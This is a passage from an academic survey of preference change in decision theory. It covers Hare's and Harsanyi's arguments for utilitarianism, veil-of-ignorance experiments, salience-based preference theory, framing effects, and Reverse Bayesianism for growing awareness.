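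Hare could reply that anyone without the matching preference hasn't fully understood. That would make the principle true by definition, but the swindler would still know everything he needed, and the argument would give him no reason to seek fuller understanding. *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, by Wlodek Rabinowicz, suggests treating Conditional Reflection as a requirement of rationality instead, perhaps with an exception for corrupt preferences. We can't support this requirement with bets, as van Fraassen did for beliefs, because Ines has no chance of becoming Pavel.

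### From several preferences to one verdict

Even with Conditional Reflection, Hare's argument has a gap. In Rabinowicz's example, a lecturer would like to cycle to work on a fine day, but two students waiting for him would prefer that he drive. His preference for cycling has a strength of 4, and theirs against it have strengths of 3 and 2. Under preference utilitarianism, he should do whatever best satisfies everyone's preferences taken together. He should therefore drive, because the preferences for and against cycling add up to 4 − 3 − 2 = −1.

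After imagining himself in each student's place, the lecturer has three preferences (+4, −3, −2), each about a different case, and only one of the cases is actual. If he cycles, he gets what he wants in the actual case and frustrates none of his preferences about the hypothetical ones, so he has nothing to weigh. Hare's requirement that moral judgements be universal means he must reach the same verdict about all three cases. But he could do this by extending his preference for cycling to the other two, where it would outweigh the opposing preferences of 3 and 2 one at a time.

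Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg proposed that he should adopt the uniform set of preferences (x, x, x) closest to the ones he started with. This is the standard of minimal change again, and the answer depends on how we measure closeness. If we use straight-line distance, x is the average, −1/3, and the lecturer should drive. If we add up the sizes of the changes, x is the middle value, −2, and he should still drive. But if the preferences were (+9, −1, −1), the two measures would disagree. The average would be +7/3, so he should cycle, while the middle value would be −1, so he should drive. With three people, the second measure amounts to a majority vote. The argument therefore leads to utilitarianism only if we have a reason to choose the first measure, and Rabinowicz admits he doesn't have a satisfying one.

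Daniel Elstein suggested that the lecturer should extend all three preferences to every case before weighing them. The lecturer would then have the same conflict in each case, and the total would always be −1. This approach is closer to what Hare had in mind, but it leaves open why the lecturer should extend each preference before reaching a moral judgement.

Zeno Vendler denied that there was a gap. He argued that when the lecturer imagines being one of the students, the lecturer is thinking of the actual situation from the student's perspective, not of another possible situation, so the preferences do conflict. But this makes Conditional Reflection harder to defend. The lecturer's concern for himself may extend to hypothetical cases in which things go badly for him, but it is unclear why it should extend to someone else's perspective.

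Ingmar Persson proposed instead that the lecturer pretend not to know which of the three cases is real, and treat them as equally likely. Driving would then have the higher expected value. Hare rejected this because he wanted to avoid make-believe in moral reasoning, but Harsanyi based his argument on a similar pretence.

### Harsanyi's impartial observer

Harsanyi imagines an observer who judges each possible state of society as though she had an equal chance of being any of its members. She needs extended preferences, which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. Let (x, i) stand for living in outcome x as person i, with i's tastes. Mongin's reconstruction of the argument has four assumptions:

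- The observer's extended preferences satisfy the rules of expected utility, so she ranks gambles over who she will be by the average of some utility function v.
- She judges x morally better than y exactly when she would prefer an equal chance of being each person in x to an equal chance of being each person in y.
- She prefers (x, i) to (y, i) exactly when person i prefers x to y.
- Every observer has the same extended preferences.

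The proof is short. By the first assumption, the value of an equal chance of being each of the n people in x is

(1/n) × [v(x, 1) + v(x, 2) + … + v(x, n)]

By the third assumption, v(x, 1) ranks outcomes as the first person does, so it can serve as that person's utility function, u₁. The same is true of everyone else. By the second assumption, the observer's moral ranking therefore follows the average

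W(x) = (1/n) × Σ uᵢ(x)

The fourth assumption makes this ranking the same for every observer.

Suppose Ana and Ben are the only two people, and there are two possible outcomes. The first gives Ana a utility of 10 and Ben a utility of 1, and the second gives each of them 5. The averages are 5.5 and 5, so Harsanyi's observer prefers the first outcome. Another observer might average the square roots of the utilities, which gives about 2.08 for the first outcome and 2.24 for the second, so she prefers the second.

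The second observer drops the third assumption if it covers gambles, as it must if she is to judge each life entirely by that person's preferences. Suppose we measure Ana's utilities by her own choices between gambles, so that she is indifferent between a certain 5 and an even chance of 10 or 0. If the observer takes the square root of each final utility, she values being Ana with the certain 5 at 2.24, but being Ana with the gamble at only 1.58. She therefore accepts Ana's ranking of certain outcomes but not of gambles.

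She could instead calculate Ana's expected utility first and then take its square root. The certain 5 and the gamble would then both be worth 2.24, so she would agree with Ana about gambles too. But she would have to drop the first assumption, because she would no longer treat all risks alike: she would be more cautious about the risk of being the wrong person than about the risks that person faces.

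### Fairness and chances

This second way of using square roots is relevant to an objection the economist Peter Diamond made in 1967. He directed it at another of Harsanyi's theorems, but it also applies to the impartial observer. Suppose we have one indivisible good, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other person. We can give it to Ana or toss a coin between her and Ben. Harsanyi's observer has a 50% chance of getting the good either way, so she is indifferent. Yet tossing the coin seems to treat Ben more fairly, just as Machina's mother thought it fairer to toss a coin for the treat.

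An observer who averages the square roots of final utilities is also indifferent between giving the good to Ana and tossing the coin, since the square roots of 0 and 1 are 0 and 1. So a dislike of unequal outcomes isn't enough to explain why the coin is fairer. But an observer who averages the square roots of each person's expected utility prefers the coin. Giving the good to Ana is worth (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5, while the coin is worth about 0.71, because it gives each person an expected utility of 0.5, whose square root is about 0.71.

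Harsanyi's defenders can reply that someone who didn't know who she was would have no reason to care whether her luck came from the coin or from being born as Ana. That is plausible as a claim about her own prospects. But Ben complains that the person handing out the good gave him no chance of it, and an imaginary observer's chance of being Ana doesn't weaken that complaint. We could include the unfairness in the description of the outcome, as we could with the mother's treat, but then Ben's utilities must already reflect a judgement about fairness, which was part of what we wanted the observer to tell us.

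### What the numbers measure

Sen and John Weymark object that Harsanyi's theorem doesn't establish utilitarianism even if we accept all its assumptions. Utilitarians want to maximise well-being, but the theorem concerns numbers that represent preferences, and many sets of numbers represent the same preferences. Suppose the numbers in (10, 1) and (5, 5) measure Ana's and Ben's well-being, and both people are cautious, choosing between gambles to maximise the expected square root of their own well-being. Harsanyi's observer could then satisfy all the assumptions by averaging the square roots, and would prefer (5, 5), while a utilitarian would prefer (10, 1).

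Mongin replies that we could add information about the strength of people's preferences, and conditions that link this strength to their choices between gambles. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) take a similar approach to Harsanyi's other theorem, which concerns a society that prefers whatever all its members prefer. They add assumptions that give its conclusion a utilitarian meaning, and regard Harsanyi's original argument as incomplete but not flawed.

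In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves defends Harsanyi more directly by denying that "well-being" has a precise quantitative meaning independent of the utilities that represent choices between gambles. If so, there is no separate scale that Harsanyi failed to measure. This is a good reply to anyone who can't say what the other scale is, but it is less convincing if we can sometimes judge directly that one improvement in a person's life is larger than another. Someone who thinks Ana would gain as much by going from 1 to 5 as from 5 to 9 can still ask why Ana's nerves about gambling should affect how much each gain counts.

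### Whether everyone can share extended preferences

Comparing utilities between people raises a further difficulty. Even if we use only utilities based on gambles, we could multiply all of Ben's by 3 and they would represent his preferences just as well. The outcomes would then be (10, 3) and (5, 15), and the second would have the higher average. Only the observer's extended preferences fix how Ben's scale compares with Ana's. If the observer counts one of Ben's original units as worth more than 1.25 of Ana's, she will prefer the equal outcome. So two observers can accept everything Ana and Ben say about their own lives and still reach opposite verdicts if their extended preferences differ.

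Harsanyi thought that observers who knew all the facts would agree in their judgements of (x, i), the prospect of living in situation x as person i. A person's preferences have causes, such as upbringing and biology, and the laws governing these causes are the same for everybody. An observer can therefore judge (x, i) by asking what she would prefer in x if the causes of i's preferences had acted on her. This also avoids a puzzle about identity. If Ines had to become Pavel completely to judge his life, she wouldn't be the one making the judgement. On Harsanyi's account, she can work out what he would feel while remaining herself.

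Mongin accepts, for the sake of argument, that observers could make all these predictions, but denies that agreeing about predictions would make their preferences agree. A banker and a shoemaker might both know exactly what it is like to be rich and worried or poor and cheerful, yet each could still prefer to be the other. Even if they agreed about whose preferences are better satisfied, neither would have to prefer being that person, since each may care about something other than how well his preferences would be satisfied. The philosopher John Broome had made the related criticism that Harsanyi treats the causes of a preference as though they were what the preference is about.

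This objection seems right. Harsanyi's argument shows at most that well-informed observers would agree about how satisfied each person is. If we think satisfaction is what matters morally, we can use those comparisons directly, but then the argument no longer derives morality from what an observer would prefer. Without the fourth assumption, the proof gives each observer her own average, in which Ana and Ben may count differently.

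The equal chances can also be disputed. Mongin distinguishes two ideas of impartiality: treating people equally, and judging as if one didn't know who one was. If the observer merely doesn't know who she will be, she need not think she is as likely to be Ana as Ben. She will prefer (10, 1) as long as her credence that she will be Ana is above 4/9. Mongin proves a version of the theorem in which such credences become the weights in her average. We could require equal probabilities because everyone deserves equal treatment, but we would then be assuming part of what the theorem was supposed to prove.

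John Rawls, who made the phrase "veil of ignorance" famous in 1971, thought people who knew nothing about their position shouldn't use probabilities. He argued they would choose whatever made the worst position as good as possible, which here is (5, 5).

### Experiments with equal chances

*Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good* (Huang, Greene and Bazerman, 2019) reports seven experiments on what people choose when they imagine not knowing who they are. Some participants first said what they would want for themselves if they had an equal chance of being anyone affected by a decision, and then gave a moral judgement about the ordinary version of the problem. Others gave only the moral judgement.

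Suttie describes one problem in *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (2019), in which a hospital could save nine earthquake victims by taking oxygen away from a patient already receiving it. Participants who had first imagined a 1 in 10 chance of being that patient and a 9 in 10 chance of being one of the victims were significantly more likely to move the oxygen. In another problem, participants from the United States chose between giving $200 to an American charity that could cure one person of blindness and giving it to an Indian charity that could cure two, and the researchers carried out one participant's choice with real money. Brancaccio and Shin report in *Want to be fair?* (2020) that participants who had first imagined a 1 in 3 chance of being the American and a 2 in 3 chance of being one of the Indians were more likely to choose the Indian charity.

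The exercise might have affected people just by making them think about probabilities or other points of view. Huang and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 735 participants about a self-driving car that could save nine pedestrians by killing its passenger. Participants in the control group also imagined being in the accident, but with a 9 in 10 chance of being the passenger. They were less willing to sacrifice the passenger than participants who had imagined an equal chance of being each person. The researchers conclude that impartial thinking caused the effect.

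The same researchers and others repeated the exercise during the pandemic, when American hospitals feared a shortage of ventilators. A doctor has one ventilator left and must choose between a 65-year-old who arrived first and a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Whichever patient gets it will live to 80. Among 414 participants, 65.8% of those who first imagined an even chance of being either patient thought it acceptable to choose the younger one, compared with 53.2% of the others. In an exact replication with 1,256 participants, the gap was smaller, at 61.2% against 53.0%. Participants who did the exercise were more likely to misunderstand the task, but the gap in the larger study was about the same when the researchers included everyone.

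The exercise made the most difference to older people. Among participants aged 60 and over, of whom there were only 110, it raised support for choosing the younger patient from 33% to 62%. This suggests the exercise reduced their bias towards patients of their own age. This result doesn't show that the doctor should choose the younger patient, since someone could think that arriving first gives a patient a claim that the exercise leaves out.

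These results also can't show whether Harsanyi or Rawls was right about what people would choose. In the oxygen and self-driving car problems someone dies whatever happens, and in the charity problem someone stays blind, so Rawls's rule doesn't favour either option. In the ventilator problem, dying at 25 is the worst result, so his rule favours the same option as a rule of saving the most years of life.

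### Helping the worst-off

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, gave people a choice on which the two theories differ. They recruited 2,508 participants for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant belonged to a group of four that harvested trees from fields of different densities. An AI assistant would help, and the participant chose whether it should collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields, or help those with the worst. Some knew which field they had when they chose, and others didn't. (The other three members of the group were computer programs, which participants learned beforehand only in the fourth study.)

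In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high for participants who didn't know their position. This estimate was very uncertain because the study had only 239 recruits, and two larger preregistered studies found ratios of 2.6 and 2.2. In the fourth study the ratio was 4.5, even though participants knew that no other human would benefit. In the fifth, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the two principles with "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the effect was no longer statistically significant. That study had just 235 recruits, so it may have missed a modest effect, but the result raises the possibility that people were responding partly to the word "disadvantaged".

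Participants' attitudes to risk explained little of what they chose behind the veil. In the first study, they accounted for 6.5% of the variation in choices, by one statistical measure, while mentions of fairness accounted for 51.2%. This suggests that people didn't treat the choice simply as a gamble over their own harvest, the way Harsanyi's observer would. However, participants explained their choices only after the harvest, so some may have cited fairness to justify a choice they had made for another reason.

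After the harvest, the researchers randomly gave each participant a new position and asked which principle they would choose for another, hypothetical round. The most informative answers came from participants whose first choice had benefited them but would no longer do so. In the second study, 66% of these participants who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst-off kept that choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest, 29% kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil, and 33% if they had known their position.

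Weidinger and colleagues take this as evidence that people still endorse choices made behind the veil after they learn where they stand. But the two groups differ in who chose to help the worst-off. Participants who knew they had a bad field could choose this out of self-interest, and we would expect them to switch once they had a good one. Those behind the veil couldn't choose it for that reason. So the gap between 66% and 30% may partly reflect who chose the principle in each group, rather than the veil's effect on their commitment to it. The first three studies found that people behind the veil were more likely to keep their choice, but the last two found no significant difference.

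The researchers recruited only people living in the United Kingdom. They told PsyPost (*DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance*, 2023) that earlier veil experiments were run in India, Sweden and the United States, and that they would like to see theirs repeated across more cultures and uses of AI. They also suggest offering more than two principles. In earlier experiments by Norman Frohlich and his co-workers, participants favoured a compromise that guaranteed everyone a minimum and otherwise aimed for a high total. Someone who preferred this compromise could not choose it in the harvesting task, and would have had to pick whichever of the two principles seemed less bad.

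## Changes in which features of the options matter

In the harvesting study, the word "disadvantaged" may have made some participants think about fairness without telling them anything new about the harvest. The colleague's question about how Ines was getting to the hills could have affected her in the same way.

Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, built a theory of preference around changes like this. Each option has some properties and lacks others. A motivational state is the set of properties that currently move the agent, which Dietrich and List call salient. A weighing relation ranks sets of properties, and it stays fixed when the motivational state changes. If M is the agent's motivational state and M(x) is the set of properties in M that option x has, then:

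she prefers x to y in state M if and only if M(x) ranks above M(y) in her weighing relation

Suppose the walk has a fine view and a long drive, and the museum has neither. Ines ranks {fine view} above the empty set, and the empty set above {fine view, long drive}. On Monday only the view matters to her, so she prefers the walk. On Thursday the drive matters to her too, so she prefers the museum. She hasn't learned anything, and her ranking of these sets hasn't changed.

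*Preference Change* works through a similar case, in which a student called Paris is choosing a degree. Medicine has a great professor but little mathematics, physics has a lot of mathematics but no great professor, and biology has neither. Her weighing relation is:

{great professor, mathematics} > {great professor} > {mathematics} > {}

To find her ranking in each state, we list the salient properties of each degree and look up their place in this order.

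| What moves her | Medicine | Physics | Biology | Her ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both properties | {great professor} | {mathematics} | {} | Medicine, physics, biology |
| Only the professor | {great professor} | {} | {} | Medicine first, the others level |
| Only mathematics | {} | {mathematics} | {} | Physics first, the others level |
| Neither | {} | {} | {} | All level |

If Paris initially cares about both mathematics and who teaches her, she can come to prefer physics by no longer caring who teaches her, even if she likes mathematics no more than before.

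### Two axioms

Dietrich and List show that a weighing relation exists if the agent's preferences satisfy two axioms. The first is that she is indifferent between options with the same salient properties. For example, if only the professor motivates Paris, and physics and biology don't differ in that respect, she can't prefer physics to biology. If she did, something else would have to be motivating her as well.

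The second axiom says that when more properties become salient, an agent's preference between two options must stay the same if neither option has any of the new properties. Paris therefore can't reverse her preference for medicine over biology just because she starts to care about mathematics, since neither degree involves much mathematics.

To see why these axioms produce a single weighing relation, suppose Ines compares {fine view} with the empty set in two states, with different options each time. A smaller state contains only the properties the two states share. Moving from either state to the smaller one removes only properties that neither option has, so her preference stays the same by the second axiom. Options with the same salient properties are interchangeable within the smaller state by the first axiom, so she must rank {fine view} against the empty set the same way in both original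 states. This argument works only if she could be in the smaller state. Otherwise, she could count the view in a walk's favour in one state and against it in another without breaking either axiom.

The second axiom doesn't apply when a property that both options have starts to matter. Suppose Ines is choosing between a steep ridge with a fine view and a gentle valley path, both a long drive away. Once the drive starts to matter, she may switch from the ridge to the valley because she doesn't want to drive home exhausted. A stronger axiom would rule out this switch, but Dietrich and List don't insist on it, because one property's effect can depend on another.

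Dietrich and List (2011), in *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change*, do exclude such cases. In that model, an option's utility is the sum of its values on each salient dimension, such as scenery or driving time. The drive would lower the utility of both walks by the same amount, so Ines would still prefer the ridge.

They also argue there that becoming moved by a property is not a kind of learning. A businessman who gives his life to charity after surviving a plane crash needn't have learned anything new about charity. Properties can also stop mattering. Someone who grows rich may no longer care how a policy affects the poor, though he remembers everything he knew about poverty.

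Dietrich and List argue that we can test this theory, even though it might seem flexible enough to explain any choice. To do so, we need to add a hypothesis about which situations make which properties salient, or even just a limit on how many can be salient at once. If at most three properties can move Ines at a time, an option can have only eight possible combinations of them, so she can't place nine options in strict order.

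### Which properties ought to matter

The theory also lets us criticise a preference that is consistent with the agent's others, either because she weighs properties badly or because the wrong properties move her. Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, present their account as mainly explanatory, but they think it can also help us ask how preferences should respond to good reasons.

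This helps with a question that dynamic consistency leaves open, which is whether to trust the earlier or the later preference. Dietrich and List describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that the tempting properties of wine would become salient inside and reverse his preference. He is right to side with his present self. But Ines seems right to side with her later self, because the hours in the car would be just as tedious whether or not she had thought about them on Monday. In both cases a newly salient property changes the preference, so to decide which preference to trust, we have to judge whether that property deserves the weight it gets.

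Which features are salient can also change how people treat each other. Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect. They get £2 each if both cooperate and £1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets £3 and the other gets nothing. A player moved only by her own money does better by defecting, whatever the other player does. If she is moved by both players' money and ranks outcomes by the total, cooperating is better, because it raises the total from £3 to £4 if the other player cooperates and from £2 to £3 if he defects. The payments and the rule that more money is better are the same in both cases.

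### A change of heart the theory can't produce

*Preference Change* points out a limit to what salience can explain. Suppose Paris dislikes mathematics, and her weighing relation is instead:

{great professor} > {} > {great professor, mathematics} > {mathematics}

She now prefers medicine to physics if at least one of the properties moves her, and is indifferent if neither does. No shift of attention can make her prefer physics. But people sometimes come to love a subject they used to hate, and for Paris to do so, her weighing relation would have to change. Dietrich and List treat that relation as stable and don't explain how it might change. *Preference Change* finds no principle of rationality that forbids such a change, and doubts that any psychological law does.

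A defender could add another property, suggesting that physics also has elegant proofs, which Paris has never noticed. If she ranks {mathematics, elegant proofs} above the empty set, she could come to prefer physics without changing her weighing relation. But if we may add a property whenever the theory fails to fit a case, we lose the testability that Dietrich and List claimed for it.

*Preference Change* also questions whether the theory describes changes in fundamental preferences. A weighing relation looks a lot like a preference among sets of properties, and the agent's preferences among options follow from it. Dietrich and List allow this interpretation, on which the agent has fixed preferences among options as she perceives them, and only her perception changes. For example, someone who can't tell a caffè latte from a flat white is indifferent between them, but may prefer one once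 she notices the difference.

### Schwarz's assessment

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, Schwarz regards the theory as a version of multi-attribute utility theory, a standard method in applied decision analysis that values an option by its combination of attributes. The theory adds that the relevant attributes can vary with the situation. Schwarz likes the general approach but isn't entirely convinced that we need this extra flexibility.

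He also thinks Dietrich and List leave it unclear what makes a property one that moves the agent. Suppose you choose coffee over peppermint tea because you prefer the taste, and the coffee comes in a red cup and the tea in a blue one. We could predict your choice equally well by supposing that only the colour of the cup moved you. To exclude this, we could say that a property counts as salient only if it is a reason for your preference. But if we use reasons to define salience, we can't also use salience to explain reasons. It would also be unclear how salience relates to attention, since you can attend to the cup's colour without its giving you a reason for anything.

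The theory also omits many things we ordinarily call reasons. If someone asks why you are carrying an umbrella, you will probably say that it's raining. But it will rain whether or not you carry one. The rain is a reason because it makes the umbrella a way to stay dry, which is what you care about. Dietrich and List's model covers only what you value, so it needs a separate account of beliefs to explain derived preferences like wanting the umbrella. This isn't a serious fault in a theory meant to explain what beliefs don't, but we can't assume that every reason a person gives is part of her motivational state.

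### Stigler and Becker on fixed tastes

Economists have often preferred to explain changes in behaviour without any change in what people fundamentally want. *What to Do about Preference Change?* (Hargreaves Heap, 2024) calls preference change a "blind spot" for the discipline. The most ambitious defence of the economists' approach is *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (Stigler and Becker, 1977), which compares tastes to the Rocky Mountains, the same next year as this year and the same for everybody.

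In Stigler and Becker's theory, people combine the goods they buy with time and skill to produce what they really want, such as the enjoyment of music. Someone who listens to a lot of music gets better at appreciating it, so each hour gives her more enjoyment. Because the same enjoyment now takes less time, she chooses to have more of it. An observer might say she has acquired a taste for music, but Stigler and Becker attribute the change to her greater skill.

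Heroin works in the opposite way. Stigler and Becker suppose that users want euphoria, and that past euphoria makes future euphoria harder to produce. Say a user takes one gram a day, which at first gives him 10 units of euphoria. Later a gram gives him only 5 units, so each unit costs twice as much. If he cuts back to 8 units, he needs 1.6 grams, so his heroin use rises by 60% while his euphoria falls. If he were more sensitive to the cost and cut back to 4 units, he would need only 0.8 grams. Stigler and Becker conclude that users' weak response to the cost of euphoria makes heroin addictive, rather than resulting from addiction as people usually suppose.

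In fashion, the desire that stays constant is for social distinction, which people get by spotting early what others will come to approve of. On this account, fashion should be strongest in things that other people see and that wear out quickly, which is why clothes have fashions and car pistons don't. It should also take up more of people's effort as society grows richer, because each person has to do more to keep up with the others.

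Stigler and Becker think it is worth assuming that tastes are fixed, because the assumption forces economists to keep looking for differences in prices and incomes. They don't claim to have proved the assumption, but they call appeals to changing tastes "a convenient crutch" for an analysis that has failed.

### Replies to Stigler and Becker

Bradley, whose formulas for revising preferences allow tastes to change, replied that the changes in belief invented to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc as a change in tastes, and no better constrained by the evidence. This reply is more convincing for heroin than for fashion. We can check whether people follow fashion less in things that nobody sees, but if the only sign that a user's capacity for euphoria has fallen is that he takes more heroin, we could equally say that he wants it more. *Preference Change* adds that heroin interferes with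 the brain, where preferences are presumably stored, so it would be surprising if the drug left every fundamental preference unchanged.

Dietrich and List consider the more general strategy of describing outcomes so finely that every apparent change in taste becomes a response to new information. They object that an agent who only learns would be dynamically consistent, and so would have no need to avoid the bar. Someone with fixed tastes wouldn't give anything up to avoid a drink that became easier to get, because he could refuse it. So Stigler and Becker could say that wine takes less effort to get once a person is inside, but that wouldn't explain why he avoids the bar.

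They also object that learning usually rules possibilities out for good, so it can't easily explain someone who switches back and forth. Learning does this when the agent becomes certain of what he learns, but not when the evidence is weaker, such as a forecast. Even so, it is hard to see what the man learns each time he enters the bar and unlearns each time he leaves.

Their last objection is that, to keep preferences fixed, the strategy has to burden the agent with beliefs and preferences about a vast number of finely described outcomes. With 20 properties that might matter, there are more than a million combinations to rank. The objection seems to apply to Dietrich and List's own theory too, since a weighing relation also ranks combinations of properties. But if no more than three properties can be salient at once, only 1,351 combinations can ever come up, and the relation needn't rank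 the rest. They also allow that the relation may be just a disposition to form certain preferences, which the agent never consults. A defender of fixed tastes could say the same about fixed tastes, so the objection counts against them only to the extent that real people attend to a few properties at a time.

### The disease problem

If attention affects preferences, two descriptions of the same options may lead to different choices. In 1981 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked students to imagine that a disease was expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option.

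Another group of 155 students chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. These are the same two programmes, but only 22% chose the certain one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently under the other wording.

The result has held up well. In 2014 Richard Klein and a large team repeated the experiment with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people, and found the effect again at roughly half its original size. Researchers disagree more about what the effect shows. David Mandel found that many people take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain programme better in the first version than in the second. In his experiments the effect disappeared when the wording made clear that the numbers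 were exact. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson also added the word "exactly" and still found a strong effect.

Most decision theorists think the students' choices are a mistake, because they accept that redescribing an outcome shouldn't change anyone's preferences. *Against extensionality*, by the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, calls this the extensionality principle and notes that it implies that every framing effect is irrational.

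We could describe the effect in Dietrich and List's theory by saying that lives saved are salient in one version and deaths in the other. They define properties by their descriptions, so two properties can differ even if exactly the same options have both. Schwarz doubts that this is enough. Saving 200 of the 600 and letting 400 die are the same result. If we count them as different properties, knowing what happens and which properties are salient may no longer tell us which of them to list for an outcome.

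### Agamemnon's choice

Bermúdez defends some framing effects. His main example is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet can't sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter Iphigenia to the goddess Artemis. Agamemnon prefers obeying Artemis to failing his ships and people, but he prefers failing them to murdering his daughter. He knows that obeying Artemis and murdering his daughter are the same act. Bermúdez (2020), in *Agamemnon and Climate Change*, calls such preferences quasi-cyclical. If the two descriptions referred to different acts, the preferences would form an ordinary ranking.

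The students in the disease problem presumably didn't know they would have answered the other version differently, and few would defend both answers once they saw them side by side. Agamemnon is aware of both descriptions from the start. Each draws attention to something that matters, and a description that mentioned neither his duty nor his daughter would leave out what makes the choice hard. Bermúdez therefore thinks a rational person can see an act in both ways and respond to each. He also thinks deliberate reframing can be useful, for instance in resisting temptation.

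One reply is that Agamemnon's preferences hold only other things being equal. He ranks the sacrifice above failing the fleet when he considers it only as obedience, and below when he considers it only as murder. Neither is an all-things-considered preference, so they don't conflict. This seems the better description of his state of mind. He has only two options, and to choose between them he needs a ranking that takes both the obedience and the murder into account. Until he has one, he is undecided, which doesn't show that he is irrational.

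Dietrich and List's theory supports this reply. If only Artemis's command moves Agamemnon, he may prefer the sacrifice, and if only his daughter's death moves him, he may prefer to abandon the war. But once both move him, the theory allows only one ranking of the two acts. It can therefore explain why Agamemnon might waver between the two preferences, but not how he could steadily hold both.

Critics have also suggested that we count the frame as part of what Agamemnon chooses. Killing Iphigenia as an act of obedience and killing her as an act of murder would then be different options, and he could rank them differently without violating extensionality. As with the dinner guest's apple, the problem is that if a difference in framing always makes a different option, the students in the disease problem did nothing wrong either. We would have to count the frame only when the agent has good reason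 to care how he conceives of the act. Agamemnon may have some reason to care, but the outcome for Iphigenia is the same under both framings.

People may also adopt whichever frame suits them. If Agamemnon wants the glory of taking Troy, he may find it easy to see the sacrifice as obedience. His reasoning might then seem sound to him but look like an excuse to everyone else. His best protection is to make himself consider the other description too, which is roughly what the extensionality principle requires.

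### When comparing options distorts judgement

Jian (2025), in *Preference Ordering and the Epistemic Peril of Comparison*, argues that putting options side by side can make us see them less accurately. Psychologists have found that people judge an object differently depending on what they compare it with, and Jian points out that a rival option can cause this contrast effect.

Suppose a buyer wants a car expensive enough to be a status symbol. Considered alone, a certain Jaguar doesn't seem expensive enough, and its other features are worth only 4 to him. A cheap Kia is worth 6 because it is roomy and uses little fuel. But next to the Kia, the Jaguar looks very expensive. He now counts it as a status symbol, which adds 10 to its value, so he values it at 14 and prefers it to the Kia. After he buys it and forgets about the Kia, the Jaguar is worth only 4 to him again.

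The car's price and the buyer's wish for status stay the same, and price is salient in both evaluations, but his judgement of how expensive the Jaguar is changes. His preferences can also be complete and transitive. In Jian's main example, Chad finds a new relationship more exciting than his marriage whenever he compares them, although he values only the marriage when he considers each on its own. He consistently ranks the new relationship first, the marriage second and being alone last. After he leaves his wife, the new relationship loses its appeal because he no longer has the marriage to contrast it with.

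This is a problem for Savage, Jeffrey and others who base rational choice on comparisons between options. They could reply that only undistorted comparisons count. But Chad doesn't know that his judgement is distorted, and theories of rationality usually assess a choice by how well it fits the person's actual attitudes. It may be good advice to tell him to act on the preference he would have had if he had judged accurately, but he couldn't reach that advice from his own point of view.

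Or they could accept that Chad chose rationally, since leaving made sense to him at the time, and add that he would still prefer the new relationship to his old marriage if he compared them. Jian objects that Chad would then have to keep judging his life against something he can no longer have. The regret may also be a comparison itself. For instance, the buyer might later be willing to pay a little to trade the Jaguar away.

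Jian admits that separate judgements can be wrong too, and doesn't conclude that we should always evaluate options separately. Someone who considers the Jaguar on its own presumably still has some idea of what cars normally cost, and that idea may be no more reliable than the comparison with the Kia. But if evaluating the options separately and together gives different answers, that is some warning that one of the answers is mistaken. Chad could have asked himself whether he would still want the new relationship if he weren't comparing it with his marriage. Jian's examples exclude people who can foresee their disappointment, because they could count it as one more consequence of the choice.

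## New concepts and new descriptions of the world

Chad had thought of both his options, though he may have compared them badly. Ines had never thought of orienteering, a sport in which people race between checkpoints with a map and compass, until someone told her about it. Philosophers call a change like hers awareness growth, which means coming to consider a possibility or concept for the first time.

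Conditioning can't determine how she should respond, because it starts from her old credences and desirabilities, and she had none for orienteering. Treating the missing credence as zero doesn't help, since conditioning would keep it at zero however much she learned about the sport.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, distinguish two ways awareness can grow. Suppose you think tonight's film must be either a thriller or a comedy. If you realise that it could be a drama, your awareness grows by expansion, because your old list was incomplete. If you instead realise that the dialogue could be easy or hard to follow, your awareness grows by refinement, because each old possibility splits in two.

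### Keeping the old ratios

The best-known rule for such cases comes from the economists Karni and Vierø (2010), in *Reverse Bayesianism*. It requires an agent to keep the ratios between her old credences unchanged when she starts to consider a new possibility.

Bradley (2022), in *Attitudes, deliberation and decisions*, gives the example of someone who thinks that only two horses, Speedy and Steady, can enter a race. Suppose Ines's credences that they will win are 0.6 and 0.4. She then learns that a third horse is running, about which she knows nothing, and gives it a credence of 0.2. Reverse Bayesianism requires her to keep her credences in Speedy and Steady in the ratio 3 to 2, so they become 0.48 and 0.32. The rule gets its name because conditioning reverses the change. If the third horse withdraws, conditioning on this returns her credences to 0.6 and 0.4.

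This changes some of her preferences but not others. If she values money at face value, a ticket that pays £100 if Speedy wins was worth £60 to her and is now worth £48. She would no longer choose it over £50 in cash, but she still prefers it to the same ticket on Steady.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from preferences. In their model, a state of the world specifies which consequence each act would have. With two acts and two possible consequences, there are four states. Discovering a third consequence adds five more, while discovering a third act splits each of the original four in two. One axiom requires the agent to rank gambles over familiar consequences as she did before, so her old utilities carry over. Another requires that, after discovering a new consequence, she rank two acts as she did when she considered only the old states, provided the acts give the same result as each other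 in every new state.

The second axiom fixes the ratios. Before Ines heard of the third horse, she was indifferent between £40 if Speedy won and £60 if Steady won, since each was worth £24. Neither bet pays anything if the third horse wins, so she must still be indifferent. This is possible only if her credence in Speedy is still one and a half times her credence in Steady. (Karni and Vierø use a similar axiom for new acts.)

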